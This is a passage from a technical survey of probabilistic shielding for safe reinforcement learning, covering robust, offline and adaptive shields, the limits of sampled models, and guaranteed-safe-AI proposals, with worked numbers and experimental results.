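The loss is zero if β is the exact least worst-case risk. Otherwise it depends on the error in β and on the slack between the limit and β at the start. For an error of 0.001 and a slack of 0.099, the bound is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.099) = 0.01. If total rewards lie between −1 and 1, the shield then reduces the reward by at most 0.02.

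If the sets contain the true probabilities, soundness carries over to the real system. Optimality carries over only approximately, because a policy that is safe in reality may exceed the risk limit in the worst case. Suppose its worst-case risk is 0.01 above the limit, while another policy's is 0.04 below. Choosing the second policy with probability 0.2 at the start brings the risk of the mixture back to the limit, since 0.8 · 0.01 = 0.2 · 0.04. This mixing causes the loss of reward, which shrinks as the sets get smaller.

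The statistical confidence and the risk limit are separate numbers. If each of ψ intervals misses the true value with probability at most τ, all of them are correct with probability at least 1 − ψτ. With 95% confidence and a risk limit of 0.05, the probability of a bad outcome in one run, counting the chance of misleading samples, is at most 0.05 + 0.95 · 0.05 = 0.0975. Lowering the risk limit to 0.001 only reduces this bound to about 0.051, so the engineer also needs much higher confidence to bring it close to 0.001.

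The experiments used two variants of each of three tasks: media streaming, a grid world with bombs and a Pacman game. A simulator provided up to 20,000 samples for each state-action pair, and the overall confidence level was 95%. In one grid world, an agent that hit a bomb had to reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for another step. A 22-state automaton tracked this requirement, and its product with the 225 grid cells had 4,950 states.

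When samples were few, a shield built from point estimates often broke the limit, while the robust shields stayed within it. As samples increased, the robust shields' reward approached that of a shield built with the true probabilities. In the slippery version of Pacman, too few samples made the sets so wide that no robust shield existed. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, with results averaged over three seeds. These are too few episodes and seeds to confirm a risk limit of 0.05 with any precision, so the proof is stronger evidence for safety.

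### Shields from old data

Sometimes an agent cannot experiment and has to learn from records of an earlier policy. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build a shield from such records. They assume that the engineer knows the unsafe states, the target states and the graph of possible transitions.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the intervals. It is simpler than the Clopper–Pearson method but usually gives wider intervals. For 20 crashes in 100 tests, the 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.34. The shield allows an action if the agent can reach a target safely with probability above 1 − θ, even for the worst probabilities in the intervals.

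With high probability, every action the shield allows meets this threshold in the real system. But like the δ-shield, it checks each action separately and does not account for risks already taken, so it does not cap the risk of the whole policy at θ.

Galesloot and colleagues combine the shield with an algorithm that improves on the old policy only where it has enough data. Where data are scarce, the algorithm copies the old policy, which may itself be unsafe. The shielded version first removes the old policy's unsafe actions and divides their probability equally among the allowed actions.

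They ran each experiment 1,000 times on four benchmarks, the largest of which was a Pacman game with about 118,000 states. The shield helped most with small data sets. For every data set size in Pacman, the average result of the worst 1% of shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs.

More data sometimes made the shielded old policy perform worse. As the intervals narrowed, more actions passed the fixed threshold θ, including some that lowered performance. An engineer who chooses θ for a small data set may therefore need a stricter value as more data arrives.

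### Shields that learn alongside the agent

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that must collect its own data while acting. They assume that the MDP's graph is known and that its transition probabilities are fixed but unknown. Every 1,000 episodes, their algorithm updates its estimates from the transitions seen so far and computes a new shield. The shield allows an action if the agent can stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 0.95. If no action qualifies, it allows the safest action and those nearly as safe.

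A cautious shield can prevent its own improvement, because if it blocks an action for lack of data, the agent never tries that action and never collects the data. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of steps and pick any action at random. When they restricted this exploration to allowed actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments. However, because the agent sometimes ignores the shield, the shield does not guarantee safety during training.

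The default intervals carry no guarantee for a finite number of samples either. They start from an assumed range, which counts as a certain number of earlier observations, and move towards the observed frequencies. If the range is 0.1 to 0.9 and counts as ten observations, 20 crashes in 100 tests change it to

(10 · 0.1 + 20)/110 ≈ 0.19 and (10 · 0.9 + 20)/110 ≈ 0.26.

This is narrower than the Clopper–Pearson interval, so the shield becomes less restrictive sooner. The intervals converge to the true probabilities if the agent tries every transition often enough.

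Brorholt and colleagues repeated each configuration 100 times. With the default settings, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes in an aircraft environment, above the 5% threshold for individual actions. In the other four environments, the rate was between 0% and 4.5%. The other plane in the aircraft environment moved at random, so its behaviour took more data to learn, and the shield mostly had to fall back on the least unsafe actions.

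The number of steps the shield looks ahead had a large effect in two environments. In *crossroads*, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows it for 100 steps. In *gravity*, the agent gets more reward by flying closer to a gravity well.

| Steps ahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
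| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

When the shield looks ahead 75 steps or fewer, it underestimates the danger on the second road and lets the agent take it. Looking further ahead removes this error but can make the agent give up most of its reward, as in *gravity*.

### One missed transition

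The faulty version of *back* showed that if every lap carries the same risk of a crash, however small, a robot that patrols forever will eventually crash with probability one. Samples can easily miss such a risk. If *back* causes a crash with probability one in a million, there is a 90% chance that the designer will see no crash in 100,000 laps. A model estimated from those laps contains no transition to a crash, so patrolling forever looks safe.

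Wider intervals do not solve this problem. After 100,000 laps without a crash, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the crash probability per lap is still 0.000037. The robust shield must therefore account for a possible crash on every lap, and in that worst case looping forever leads to a crash with probability 1. The only alternative is a delivery attempt, whose risk is at least 0.2, so no shield can meet the limit of 0.1. More laps lower the upper bound but never to 0, so they don't help even if *back* is free of faults.

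The shield therefore needs information that samples alone cannot provide. The offline and adaptive shields get it from the graph, which settles whether the loop is an end component whatever the exact probabilities are. If *back* can lead only to the dock, the loop is an end component. If *back* can also lead to a crash, it isn't, because each pass has a positive probability of leaving the loop.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues also test a version that is not given the graph, only a minimum probability p_min for every possible transition. If the lower bounds for the observed transitions sum to more than 1 − p_min, no other transition is possible. For p_min = 0.01 and a 95% interval, 368 laps without a crash are enough to rule out a fault in *back*. For p_min = 0.000001, it takes about 3.7 million. If the designer assumes 0.01 but the true fault has probability one in a million, the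 shield accepts the leaking loop and its guarantee no longer holds.

Even when the graph is correct, small errors in the estimated probabilities can grow over long runs. One of the optimality bounds for the robust shield includes the longest expected time before a run either violates the requirement or becomes permanently safe. The general estimate for this time is n/qⁿ, where n is the number of product states and q depends on the smallest transition probabilities. For n = 10 and q = 0.1, it is 10¹¹ steps. The resulting bound on the lost reward is too loose to be useful unless the estimated probabilities are almost exact. The safety guarantee does not depend on this bound.

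Discounting and finite horizons avoid the sudden change. A fault with probability one in a million per step adds at most 0.0001 to the risk over 100 steps, and about the same to a discounted cost with factor 0.99. ProSh therefore does not need the graph or a smallest probability, although a critic trained without examples of the fault will still underestimate its cost. However, the requirement is weaker, and the crossroads experiment shows what happens when the horizon is too short.

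### The model and the world

All the guarantees above that do not depend on a learned critic assume that the model includes every relevant state. This assumption is also central to a broader proposal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. It calls for a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model.

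Researchers have since built all three parts for small systems. In the robust shield, the sets of probabilities are the model, a temporal-logic formula with a risk limit is the specification, and the inequalities for β and the budgets provide the proof. Farkas certificates provide the proof for several constraints at once when the probabilities are known.

Choosing a model is much harder in an open environment. The robot's intervals can account for an unknown crash probability, but not for a child who runs into the corridor if the model has no state for people. More samples of deliveries in an empty building would narrow the intervals without adding that state. The probabilities can also change. If the floor becomes slippery in winter, intervals from the summer may no longer contain the true crash probability, and their 95% confidence does not apply to the new conditions.

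A safety model can leave out most details of the environment if they don't affect safety. In the robust Pacman experiment, 28 free cells allowed up to 2²⁸ arrangements of coins, but coins do not affect whether the ghost catches the agent, so a safety model with 4,624 states was enough. This works well when someone can establish which details are irrelevant. In an open environment, that judgement also needs justification.

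An engineer can also make the model more cautious, for example by allowing a person to appear in any corridor at any time. The proof then covers more situations, but the shield may have to forbid almost everything, as it did when the Pacman intervals were too wide. Restricting the robot to a fenced warehouse makes a useful proof more likely, because the fence helps make the model true.

A third option is to compare the model's predictions with what happens while the system runs, and to switch to a simple backup controller when they differ. A rising rate of failed deliveries could reveal a slippery floor before the risk becomes serious. But if the model leaves out a rare event, the first sign of the error may be an accident caused by that event.
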